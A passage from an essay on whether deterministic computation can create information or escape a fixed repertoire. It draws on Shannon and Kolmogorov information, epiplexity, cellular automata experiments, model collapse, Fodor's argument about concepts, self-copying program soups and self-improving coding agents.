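A learner can also become better than the people it learned from. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move in chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, which is beginner level. The network played at a rating of about 1,500 when it nearly always chose the move to which it gave the highest probability, and the improvement depended on this reduction in randomness. They argue that weak players make different mistakes, so the most common choice among many of them is often better than any one player's.

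AlphaGo, too, began by training on about 30 million positions from human games. David Silver, who led the project, told *Wired* that the network estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. The program had learned to predict human moves, but after further training against itself and a search of its own, it chose this unlikely one.

Data can also contain things that the people who collected it don't know about. Astronomers at the Lowell Observatory in Arizona photographed Pluto twice in 1915 while looking for a new planet, but didn't notice it. Clyde Tombaugh discovered it there fifteen years later, on new photographs. The earlier astronomers had chosen the telescope, the patch of sky and the exposure, but they didn't know that Pluto was in their photographs.

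## Whether deterministic computation can create information

If "specified" means entailed, step 3 of the argument from determinism has an exact mathematical counterpart. Adriaans (2012), in *Facticity as the amount of self-descriptive information in a data set*, states the conclusion: "By nature deterministic processes can not generate new information." Adriaans's reason is that information goes with uncertainty, while the future of a deterministic process is completely known.

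Two theories of information contain theorems that support the claim that deterministic computation cannot create information. Claude Shannon founded one in 1948, and Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the other in the 1960s. The theorems are correct, but the two theories define information differently, and neither definition is quite what people mean when they say that somebody has learned something.

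### Information about the world

Shannon measured information by the uncertainty it removes. The toss of a fair coin carries one bit. The suit of a playing card carries two, because there are four equally likely suits. In general, a quantity X whose possible values have probabilities p has the entropy

H(X) = Σ p log₂(1/p)

The *mutual information* I(X;W) is the amount by which learning X reduces someone's uncertainty about W. The data processing inequality is about any Y that a process makes from X without consulting W again:

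I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

Suppose a friend draws a card and tells a computer only its colour. Let W be the suit and X the colour. Knowing the colour removes one of the two bits of uncertainty about the suit. A program can translate the word "red" into Latin or encrypt it, and the result will still carry one bit about the suit. If the program prints "card" for both colours, its output carries none. No program can get both bits from the colour alone.

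The proof is short. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to machine learning, where X is the training data and Y is the trained model. It counts what X and Y together reveal about W in two different orders:

I(X;W) + I(Y;W | X) = I(Y;W) + I(X;W | Y)

The bar means "for someone who already knows". Since Y comes from X alone, someone who knows X learns nothing more about W from Y, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(Y;W) cannot exceed I(X;W).

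This proof doesn't require the process to be deterministic, and Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) note in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that the inequality also holds for random processing. Suppose the program tosses a coin to choose between printing "hearts" and "diamonds" when it receives "red", and between "spades" and "clubs" when it receives "black". Its output now has four equally likely values, so its entropy is two bits instead of one. But the extra bit describes the coin toss, so anyone who reads "hearts" still knows only that the card is red.

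*Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) makes the same point about communication in general. A noisy channel generates information whenever one message can turn into several, but that information is unrelated to any earlier message. Training a neural network usually involves plenty of such noise, in the starting weights and the order of the examples. Li and colleagues accept that this noise can change the course of training, but it adds no information about the source of the data unless it is correlated with that source.

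Researchers sometimes enlarge a small data set by training a model on it and adding samples drawn from the model. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) compares this to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but not resolution. The samples can still improve an estimate, but only by biasing it in a helpful direction, as smoothing a jagged curve can bring it closer to the true one.

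Step 4 is therefore wrong for information about the world. If a machine has information about the world that was not in its data, that information cannot have come from a random number generator.

### The length of the shortest program

Shannon's measure of information requires probabilities, and it is hard to assign one to a particular novel. Kolmogorov thought the measure suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but he doubted that it could measure the information in a novel. Grünwald and Vitányi add that a source with only two possible messages has at most one bit of entropy, even if both messages are very complicated.

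The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops, with no limit on running time. For any computable function f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a fixed cost for joining two programs together. To print f(x), a computer can run the shortest program for x and pass the result to the shortest program for f. The shortest program for f(x) may be shorter than this combination but can't be longer.

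The million decimals of π that Guilloud and Bouyer computed show how low the bound can be. Written out, they take about 3.3 million bits. Let f be a program that prints as many decimals of π as its input specifies, and let x be the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits. If f is 500 characters long, it takes about 4,000 bits, so the million decimals have a complexity of little more than that. The same program could print a billion decimals with about ten more bits of input.

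The same reasoning applies to every deterministic machine. Anyone who has the program, the input and the number of steps so far can reconstruct the machine's state, so running the machine adds only the information needed to write down that number. After a trillion steps, this is about 40 bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. AlphaZero's rules, learning procedure and seed have a short description. If we also fix the timing of its processors, its many megabytes of weights have a short description too, so by this measure it learned almost nothing from its millions of games.

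Adriaans goes further and says that ordinary computing usually destroys information. Adding 7 and 8 gives 15, and nobody can recover the 7 and the 8 from the 15.

Randomness does make a difference here. Grünwald and Vitányi consider the task of producing strings whose complexity is at least half their length. No deterministic process can keep doing this for longer and longer strings, because its program is a description of its output and would soon be less than half as long as that output. Flipping a fair coin works almost every time, because few strings have short programs. Fewer than one string in 2^c has a program that is c or more bits shorter than the string, so the chance of being able to compress a record of 1,000 coin flips by 20 bits is less than one in a million.

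A defender of step 4 can fairly say that a machine with a coin can do this and a deterministic machine can't. But the flips have high complexity only because they contain no pattern that would shorten their description. Adriaans remarks that, by the usual measures, the most informative television broadcast would be pure noise. To avoid this result, Adriaans separates the part of a string's shortest description that captures its regularities from the part that lists the accidental details, and proves that random strings have nothing in the first part. Flipping coins therefore produces complexity but no structure. Adriaans thinks that learning and game playing increase both, which is hard to reconcile with the remark about deterministic processes, since a deterministic program can play chess against itself.

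### Levin's limit and Bennett's depth

In the 1970s and 1980s Leonid Levin proved counterparts of the data processing inequality for individual strings, where there are no probabilities to average over. The information that x contains about y is K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), where K is the length of the shortest description. This is roughly the number of bits saved by describing the two strings together. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that a deterministic program q can raise this by at most about K(q). The bound includes K(q) because a programmer might have written y into the program.

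A process that flips coins might gain information about y by luck, but the chance that it gains d bits falls in proportion to 2^−d. Someone who guesses 30 bits of a password by flipping a coin will succeed about once in a billion attempts.

Levin later applied the idea to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list settles every statement of arithmetic. There are many consistent completions, which do settle every statement, but Levin proved that coin flips have only a vanishing probability of producing one, even though they can produce complex strings that no program can. All these completions share information about one particular infinite sequence, and no mixture of computing and guessing will obtain a substantial amount of that information.

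These results limit what a process can produce, however long it runs. In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett introduced *logical depth*, which takes running time into account. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to produce a string. A million zeros are shallow because a tiny program prints them quickly. A million coin flips are shallow too, because their shortest program is essentially an instruction to print a stored copy of them.

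A deep object has a short description, but computing the object from that description takes a long time. A likely example is the table of perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, which a supercomputer in Moscow took months to complete in 2012. The rules of chess entail the whole table, which fills about 140 terabytes. The table may not be deep, because nobody has ruled out a much faster program of similar length.

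Bennett's slow-growth law states that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast process that uses coin flips can do so only with a small probability. A slow deterministic process can make a shallow object deep. If depth is what a long computation adds, then randomness cannot substitute for running time.

### An observer with limited time

Guilloud and Bouyer did not know the millionth digit of π before their deterministic program printed it. Adriaans writes that the future of a deterministic process is completely known, but only an observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from such a program. Finzi and colleagues trace the puzzle to the fact that both theories of information assume such an observer, and they propose measuring information for observers who can compute for only a limited number of steps, T.

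Such an observer describes data in two parts. The first is a program P that assigns a probability to every possible data set. The second is a code that picks out the actual data, which needs log₂(1/P(x)) bits, so likely data get short codes. Among the programs that finish in T steps, the best one makes this total as small as possible:

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure this observer can extract. The average code length is the *time-bounded entropy*, the amount that stays unpredictable. For 1,000 flips of a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the program records little more than the number 0.9, so epiplexity is low. The code takes about 469 bits, so entropy is moderate. For 1,000 flips of a fair coin, the code takes 1,000 bits.

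With these definitions a deterministic program can increase the amount of information. The simplest case is a pseudo-random generator of the kind used in cryptography, whose outputs no fast test can tell from coin flips. One software library, JAX, makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. John von Neumann joked that anyone who makes random digits by arithmetic is living "in a state of sin", and in Kolmogorov's terms he was right, because the output is never much more complex than the seed. But Finzi and colleagues prove that if G stretches a random seed of k bits to n bits, then

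H_T(output) − H_T(seed) > n − k − nε − c

Here ε is the negligible advantage a fast test might have, c is a constant, and "fast" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. If such a generator stretches 256 bits to a million, the Shannon entropy stays at 256 bits, while the time-bounded entropy rises to nearly a million.

The proof uses compression to build a test for randomness. Suppose a fast program P could compress the generator's outputs noticeably by giving them probabilities well above 1 in 2^n. The test flags every string to which P gives a probability of at least 1 in 2^(n−t). Because the probabilities add up to one, there are at most 2^(n−t) such strings, so the test flags a truly random string with probability at most 1 in 2^t. If it flagged the generator's outputs much more often, it would distinguish them from random strings, which no fast test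 can do.

The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, as most cryptographers believe. It also doesn't tell us much about learning, because the new information is the kind that coin flips provide. Finzi and colleagues prove that the generator's output has almost no epiplexity. They turned to experiments to show that a deterministic process can create something worth learning.

### Three rules for a row of cells

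An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules, each with its own number. Finzi and colleagues used rows of 64 cells. They started each row at random, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The data for each rule came to 100 million tokens, the small units a language model divides its input into.

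| Rule | What each cell does at each step | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value | Low | Low |
| 30 | Takes its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Changes if at least one of its neighbours is on | Medium | High |

The models learned to predict rule 15 almost immediately. The rule flips each cell as it shifts the pattern sideways, but the flips cancel out after an even number of steps, leaving only the shift. The models made no progress with rule 30, whose output was effectively random to them. With rule 54, their predictions improved slowly throughout training. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, and a model that recognises them can predict part of the result without working through all 48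 steps.

The starting rows were equally random under all three rules, so chance can't explain why only rule 54 gave the models so much to learn. The rules' programs are also about equally short and take about equally long to run. Someone with unlimited time could simply apply the rule, so the final row would contain nothing new for them under any of the three.

The researchers estimated epiplexity from the learning curve. At each stage of training, they took the difference between the model's current error and its final error, then added up the differences. The total is small if the error never falls or falls at once, and large if the model keeps improving for a long time. They acknowledge that this method isn't rigorous. A stricter method, in which a second model learns from the first, usually gives figures several times smaller, though the two methods mostly agree on which data sets contain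 more structure.

A model can also learn a method that the program behind its data never used. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with a murder mystery, whose author can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, while a reader has to infer the murderer from the clues. In their experiment, a program made up a table giving the probability of each of eight symbols given the previous one, and used it to generate sequences of 512 symbols. The model received the sequence and a copy of the table with parts deleted. The program only looked up probabilities, but the trained model's error fell to a level it could reach only by using the visible parts of the table and estimating the missing ones from the sequence so far. Measured epiplexity was higher when some of the table was missing than when all or none of it was.

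The theory lags behind these experiments. Finzi and colleagues prove that data with growing epiplexity exist, but they guarantee only logarithmic growth, in which doubling the length of the data adds a constant amount. They think a deterministic program can probably produce data with far more epiplexity than the program's length, but they haven't proved it.

The amount of structure also depends on how much computing power the observer has. In another experiment with rule 54, some models could write out the intermediate rows before giving the last one. With little computing time, these models did worse than those that predicted the last row directly. Past a certain amount of computing time, they suddenly did better and their epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned just to apply the rule repeatedly. The other models had learned about travelling patterns, and this knowledge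 substituted for computing time.

What the observer already has also matters. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated prices can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. A defender of the argument from determinism might cite this, since people have the code of the machines they build, but the code is enough only for someone who also has time to run it.

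### Where new facts have to come from

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, take a more cautious view. They agree that limited learners can get more out of the same data by computing longer, but they describe this as access to information that was already there. Their example amounts to a row of boxes, one of which contains a coin. A photograph of all the open boxes settles where the coin is. Someone who has looked at only b of the n boxes has, on average, this many bits about its position:

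log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b)

With eight boxes, knowing the coin's location amounts to three bits. Looking in four boxes gives two bits on average, and looking in seven gives all three, since a coin that isn't in those must be in the eighth. The photograph doesn't change, so further looking cannot yield a fourth bit. Learning something that isn't in the photograph, such as who put the coin there, requires a new observation.

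Zenil and colleagues use this to argue against the idea that an AI system could improve without limit by training on its own output. Suppose a new model learns to match an old model's output. The new model's average error is the entropy of that output plus a term for how far the two models differ. That term is smallest, at zero, when the new model is an exact copy of the old one, so even perfect training brings no improvement.

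Imperfect training reduces the diversity of outputs from one generation of models to the next. If each generation learns only the frequencies in N samples from the one before, the chance that two random outputs differ, a measure of diversity, falls on average by a fraction 1/N each time. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 100 generations. The random sampling causes this loss.

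Li and colleagues saw a similar decline. They trained a language model to infer a user's requirements and judge whether other models' answers met them. They then repeatedly retrained it on its own judgements. The answers under review stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each time, until it rejected nearly all of them.

Outside data can correct the error even as its share shrinks, though. In a simple model by Zenil and colleagues, each generation mixes some real data with its predecessor's output. If the real share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, the original error shrinks towards zero. If the share falls faster, to a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half the original error remains permanently.

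Li and colleagues count as outside information anything that helps to select good outputs and doesn't simply follow from the model's current state. It need not be data, and can be a proof checker, a test that runs a program, or a fixed judge. In their account, randomness also helps by supplying varied attempts for the checker to choose from. But the information comes from the checker, and a pseudo-random generator can supply the variety.

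Self-play looks like a counterexample, since AlphaZero learned only from its own games. Zenil and colleagues reply that the rules of chess and the definition of a win lie outside the network and determine which of its games count as successes. Finzi and colleagues describe AlphaZero as running in a closed environment. The two groups agree about what happened and disagree only about where to draw the boundary. The rules are outside information if the boundary is drawn around the network, but if it is drawn around the whole program, the program became much better at chess with nothing coming in from outside.

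The argument from determinism is about the whole program, so the second boundary is the relevant one. A learner with the rules and unlimited time would not need a proof checker or a record of who won, because it could work out for itself which proofs are valid and who won. These checks help real learners because their time is limited.

### Consequences and contingent facts

A deterministic machine can learn what follows from its rules and data by computing for long enough. For example, it can work out the factors of a large number from the number itself. Other facts, such as the width of an unmeasured pipe, are contingent, meaning that they don't follow from the machine's rules and data. The machine needs an observation to learn a contingent fact, but it can make one and remain deterministic, as the tap program did with its meter.

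In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unknown planet lay further out. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the position he predicted. He later applied similar reasoning to Mercury's orbit and predicted another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Vulcan does not exist, and in 1915 Einstein explained the irregularity in Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. In both cases, Le Verrier calculated what the records implied, assuming that Newton's theory was right and an unseen body caused the irregularities. Astronomers needed telescopes to find out that these assumptions held for Uranus but not for Mercury.

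Particle physicists face the same limit with machine learning. The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions a second, and its trigger systems must select which to keep within microseconds. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, point out that a larger model cannot recover what the detectors did not record. Rotating pictures of galaxies to make more training examples adds no evidence either, since it only expresses the fact that a galaxy can face any direction. But they also accept that a deterministic calculation can let a limited learner use structure it could not otherwise have reached.

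Much of the dispute is about words. Adriaans measures information by the shortest program, however long it takes to run, and by that measure deterministic processes create practically none. Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that an observer has time to run, and they find that deterministic processes can create a great deal. Both claims can be right because they use different measures. Whether to say that a long calculation creates knowledge or uncovers it is also largely a matter of taste, as long as everyone agrees that nobody had the result beforehand.

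Researchers disagree about how far a machine could get by only working out the consequences of what it was given. Mathematics and chess consist almost entirely of such consequences, and the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how much can remain undiscovered in axioms that everyone has. Zenil and colleagues think science is different, because someone investigating an unfamiliar process has to work out what to measure and which experiment would distinguish between rival explanations. If they are right, a machine would need repeated contact with the world, but their argument doesn't require it to be non-deterministic.

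Finzi and colleagues mention that if a large enough computer could simulate the processes that produce natural data, simulated data could in principle replace all the data that people now collect. The two kinds of fact would then be harder to distinguish, because every observation would be a consequence of the simulation's laws and starting state. But somebody would first have to find out the starting state, which they could not calculate from the laws.

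## Whether a deterministic learner is confined to a fixed repertoire

Given enough time and the right instruments, a deterministic machine can work out consequences and discover contingent facts. But its makers fixed its rules at the start, and those rules might still confine it to a fixed set of things it could ever know or do.

In 2018, Arjonilla and Kobayashi gave the most explicit argument of this kind, concluding that general learning requires a true random generator. If they are right, step 4 of the argument from determinism holds whatever "specified" means.

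### A machine that rewrites its own rules

Arjonilla and Kobayashi consider a Turing machine that stores its own rules on its tape and can rewrite them as it learns. The rules take up a finite stretch of tape, which can hold only a finite number of different sets of rules. Because the machine is deterministic, each set leads to exactly one next set, so some set must eventually recur. From then on the machine repeats the same cycle and never reaches a set of rules outside it. Adding a pseudo-random generator would not prevent this, because the generator would be part of the deterministic machine.

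Suppose the stretch that encodes the rules is three bits long, which allows eight sets of rules. If 001 leads to 100, 100 leads to 110, and 110 leads back to 001, a machine that starts at 001 will never use the other five. A coin flip could move it to one of them.

The claim that each set of rules leads to one particular next set is mistaken, because what a Turing machine does next also depends on the rest of its tape. For example, a machine could have only two sets of rules, A and B, and keep a tally elsewhere on the tape. It could use A once and then B, A twice and then B, A three times and then B, and so on. It would keep returning to both sets, but the sequence would never settle into a cycle, because the tally would keep growing.

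Input has the same effect. If somebody moves the tap program to a wider pipe, the same current weight will lead to a different next weight.

Even a deterministic machine that ends in a cycle can still reach every possible setting. A three-bit counter goes through 000, 001, 010 and so on up to 111 before it starts again, so it visits all eight settings in eight steps. A machine that picks each setting by flipping three coins needs about 22 tries on average to produce all eight, and no number of tries guarantees that it will.

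A defender's reply that counting isn't learning, because a counter passes through a good set of rules without detecting it, would apply equally to a machine that flips coins. Either machine needs a test for when to stop, such as the error on a set of meter readings, and a deterministic machine can run that test.

### Running every program

A machine also doesn't have to change its own rules to do something new. In 1936 Turing described a universal machine, which has one fixed set of rules and can do the work of any other Turing machine if its tape holds a description of that machine. The rules can be very simple. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. With enough memory, programs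 that use only this instruction can do anything a computer can do.

A universal machine can also search through all programs systematically. It can run the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. If it ran each program to the end before starting the next, it would get stuck on the first one that never stops. Taking turns gives every program as many steps as it needs, so the search can eventually reach any set of rules a program can express, without involving chance.

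This search can take a very long time. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a version that gives each program a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. If some program of n bits solves a problem, and the machine can check solutions quickly, the search takes roughly 2^n times as long as that program would take alone. That factor is about a million for a 20-bit program, and the search is hopeless for a 4,000-bit program, which is about 500 characters of code. Practical learning programs therefore use clues about where to search, as the tap program does when it uses the size of its error to correct its weight.

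A learner can also find the right program without knowing that it is right. A learner that sees the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 can adopt the first program on its list that prints them, and move down the list whenever a new number proves it wrong. If every program on the list keeps printing numbers and one of them is correct, the learner will eventually reach a correct one and stay there. This doesn't work for a list of all programs, because some of them stop printing and no general method can determine which, so the learner might wait forever for a program's next number.

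### What limited memory rules out

A weaker version of Arjonilla and Kobayashi's conclusion is true. A deterministic machine with n bits of memory and no input has 2^n possible states, so it must return to an earlier state within 2^n steps and then repeat itself for ever. The n bits include any tally or notes the machine keeps, not just the memory that holds its rules.

For most purposes this limit is remote. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which allows about 10^2466 states. Even an 89-bit counter, which takes up about as much space as eleven letters, would need nearly 20 billion years to return to its starting point at a billion steps a second. Most machines start repeating before they have gone through every possible state. If each state's successor were chosen at random and then fixed, a machine with one kilobyte would typically repeat after about 10^1233 steps.

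A machine that makes random choices can avoid exact repetition, because when it returns to a state it may move to a different next state than before. But randomness doesn't give it any more states. With one kilobyte of memory it still has about 10^2466 of them, and whatever it has learned at a given moment must fit into one. Each added bit of memory doubles that number, so adding memory enlarges the machine's possible repertoire.

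### Fodor's argument about concepts

A learner with unlimited memory might still be confined by what it can express. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people are confined in this way. Suppose an experimenter shows a learner coloured shapes and says whether each one is a "dax", until the learner works out that a dax is anything both red and square. In Fodor's view, the learner does this by framing hypotheses and testing them on the examples. But a person who can frame the hypothesis "a dax is anything red and square" can already think of things as red and square. The learner has only found out that "dax" is a word for them. On this view, learning can show people which of their thoughts are true, but it can't give them thoughts they were unable to have before.

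Fodor accepted the surprising consequence that most concepts we have single words for are unlearned. Hilary Putnam objected in 1988 that evolution could hardly have given us concepts of carburettors and bureaucrats before either existed.

Fodor's argument restricts a learner less the more the learner can build from what it already has. If its language is universal, its fixed repertoire contains every program, so Fodor's conclusion is true but excludes no hypothesis that a computer could hold. Being able to express a hypothesis also doesn't mean the learner has already thought of it, just as someone with a typewriter can express every English novel without having thought of any of them. A neural network with a fixed number of weights is more restricted, but this is the same memory limit discussed earlier.

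The psychologist Susan Carey disputes Fodor's conclusion more directly in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), using the way children learn to count. Two-year-olds can often recite "one, two, three, four" as they would a nursery rhyme. They learn what "one" means, then some months later "two", and then "three", relying on an early ability to keep track of a few objects at once. At around four they notice that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before, and they can then use the whole list. Carey argues that neither the memorized list nor the early ability could express "seven", so the child has gained a new concept through a process she calls bootstrapping. Fodor's defenders answer that the child must already have been able to think "each word means one more".

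In 2012 Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman built a computer model of this process. Their program could combine operations on small sets and define a procedure that calls itself. As it saw more examples of counting, it learned "one", "two" and "three" in turn and then jumped to a rule for the whole list. The program had the operations needed to build that rule from the start, so both sides can cite the result as support.

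Fodor's argument doesn't support step 4, whoever is right about children. If the argument confines deterministic machines to a fixed repertoire, it also confines people, and any machine that flips coins to choose its next hypothesis, because a learner must be able to express a hypothesis before trying it. Fodor did allow that accidents, such as a brick on the head, can change the concepts someone has, but he didn't call that learning.

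### Novel and learnable

So far, "repertoire" has meant everything a learner could ever reach. Researchers who study open-ended improvement are more interested in whether a system keeps producing new things that are worth having. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define this in terms of an observer who watches a system's products appear one at a time and tries to predict the later ones. The products might be designs, proofs, or successive versions of a game-playing program. Let L(t,T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t. A system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

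- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with L(t,T′) > L(t,T).
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, L(t′,T) < L(t,T).

Under the novelty condition, an observer who stops learning will always meet a later product that is harder to predict. Under the learnability condition, seeing more of the earlier products always helps the observer predict later ones.

Hughes and colleagues use a television that shows only static to explain why open-endedness requires both novelty and learnability. Suppose each dot on the screen takes one of eight shades of grey at random. Once a viewer learns that all eight are equally likely, describing each dot takes three bits. That number never rises, so the static is no longer novel, even though nobody can predict the next shade. If somebody keeps changing the channel to arbitrary new kinds of static, the viewer will keep meeting something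 new. But learning the old channels doesn't help with the next one, so the result isn't learnable. More randomness therefore doesn't make a system open-ended.

The definition doesn't mention determinism, and whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A machine that designs aircraft could be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and familiar to an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace. Epiplexity similarly depends on the observer. For an observer with unlimited memory, a closed deterministic machine stops being novel once it has completed its cycle. Adding random choices to the machine makes little difference, because the observer can learn the odds of every move, after which only random noise remains unpredictable.

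Hughes and colleagues therefore allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon. One of their examples is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible variations. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training because of the tasks' limited variety and the size of its neural network. POET, which breeds obstacle courses together with agents that learn to cross them, will stop once its agents can cross every kind of terrain it can describe. A language model trained on a fixed collection of text isn't open-ended for anyone who can model that collection. Both AdA and POET used randomness in training, but their horizons came from the worlds people built for them and the size of the learner.

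### Cells with changing rules

A closed row of w on-off cells, like those governed by rules 15, 30 and 54, must repeat within 2^w steps if its rule is fixed. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) used this memory limit as a standard in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*. They counted a row's history as open-ended if it ran for more than 2^w steps without repeating and no single fixed rule could have produced it.

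A row can meet this standard only if something changes its rule as it runs. Adams and colleagues tried three ways of changing a rule's eight bits. Two were deterministic and used a second row with a fixed rule of its own. In one, a bit flips whenever its three-cell pattern occurs in the main row at least as often, relative to length, as in the second row. For example, the pattern on-off-on occurred more often in a four-cell row under rule 30 than in the second row, so one bit flipped and rule 30 became rule 62. In the other deterministic version, the main row takes the second row's eight cells as its new rule. The random version has no second row, and each bit flips with a probability of one half at every step.

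The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that met the standard. Under a fixed rule, none did.

| Cells in the main row | Both rows affect the rule, equal widths | Both rows affect the rule, second row 2.5 times as wide | Second row alone sets the rule | Coin flips change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
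| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.70 | 0.00047 |

Coin flips did better than two rows of equal width when the main row had three or four cells, but they did more than two thousand times worse when it had seven. A second row that set the rule by itself beat the coin flips at every width.

This doesn't show that randomness is generally bad for open-endedness, because the random version can get permanently stuck. Once all the cells in a row are the same, every rule produces another row of identical cells. At each step, a randomly flipped rule has at least a 1 in 128 chance of causing this, however wide the row is, but the number of steps the row must go without getting stuck doubles with each added cell. Adams and colleagues recognise that randomly changing the cells instead of the rules would avoid the problem.

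The experiment's standard is also modest, since a row of seven cells only has to run for more than 128 steps without repeating. The two seven-cell rows and the changing rule hold 22 bits in total, so the whole system must still repeat within about 4.2 million steps. The main row exceeds its own limit by using the second row's memory. But the second row can be deterministic too, so the experiment does refute the claim that only chance could take a row past its limit.

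### Programs that copy themselves

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether something like life could begin inside a computer. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random characters in a language called BFF. Only ten of the 256 possible characters do anything. In each round, the computer paired up the programs, joined each pair end to end, ran the result for a limited number of steps and separated the two halves. BFF programs can overwrite themselves and their partners. The researchers used no score or reward and did not supply a program that could copy itself.

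Self-copying programs nevertheless appeared and took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of runs with a small rate of random mutation. To the researchers' surprise, the proportion rose to about 50% when they switched mutation off and used a fixed sequence of pairings. Copying programs were rarely present at the start, since only 3 of 1,000 short runs ended in a takeover. The starting characters came from a pseudo-random generator and everything after that was ordinary computation, so a deterministic process produced self-copying programs that nobody had written.

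The same team at Google later changed part of its explanation. The first experiments could detect a copying program only after it had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests each program directly, and they compared the soup with simply generating random programs until one could copy itself:

| Method | Average number of programs tested before one copied itself |
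|---|---|
| Random programs, all characters equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random programs, half their characters working instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one especially useful number added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup beat blind guessing, but informed guessing easily beat the soup. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs isn't an unusually powerful way to search, although only interaction lets a copying program spread. The results give some support to the case for randomness, since every row of the table except the soup's describes random guessing, but the large differences between those rows came from what the researchers knew about the language. The useful number was 64, the length of a program, which makes it easier to copy from the start of one program to the start of the next.

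A system that can express a program won't necessarily find it. Copying programs can be written in SUBLEQ, and when the researchers put one in, its copies quickly took over. But none appeared by itself, even after billions of runs. The shortest one the researchers could write was 60 characters long, but none appeared in a variant of the language that allowed a 25-character version either. The soups also didn't keep producing more remarkable programs. In long runs with another language, Forth, the copying programs kept changing but stayed broadly similar.

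### Agents that rewrite their own code

Recent attempts at open-ended improvement start from a system that already contains a great deal of knowledge. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a coding agent, a language model plus ordinary code that gives it tools and a way of working. At each round the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent reads the records of its own failures, proposes a change to its code, and makes it. The new version then takes a programming test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, whereas the Darwin version relies on tests.

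After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. Two of the versions leading to the best agent did worse than the versions they were built from, and a system that always builds on its latest version has trouble recovering from such setbacks. In another comparison, the original agent made all the changes and never got better at making them, and gains tapered off quickly.

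The language model stayed frozen throughout, and Zhang and colleagues say its abilities limit the system. They also fixed how the archive works and how the system chooses parents. They leave open whether the system would have kept improving in a longer run.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a successor, got further by making better use of the archive. It let an agent compare its failures on several tasks, or compare its own attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch of the family tree. With the language model's weights unchanged, the score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, rose from 50.8% to about 93%. With a stronger model, the finished code scored 96.9%, which leaves little room for the test to measure further improvement. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the gain was smaller, from 68.3% to 78.3%. Liu and colleagues ran few repetitions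 because of the cost, so there is some doubt about how much luck affected the result.

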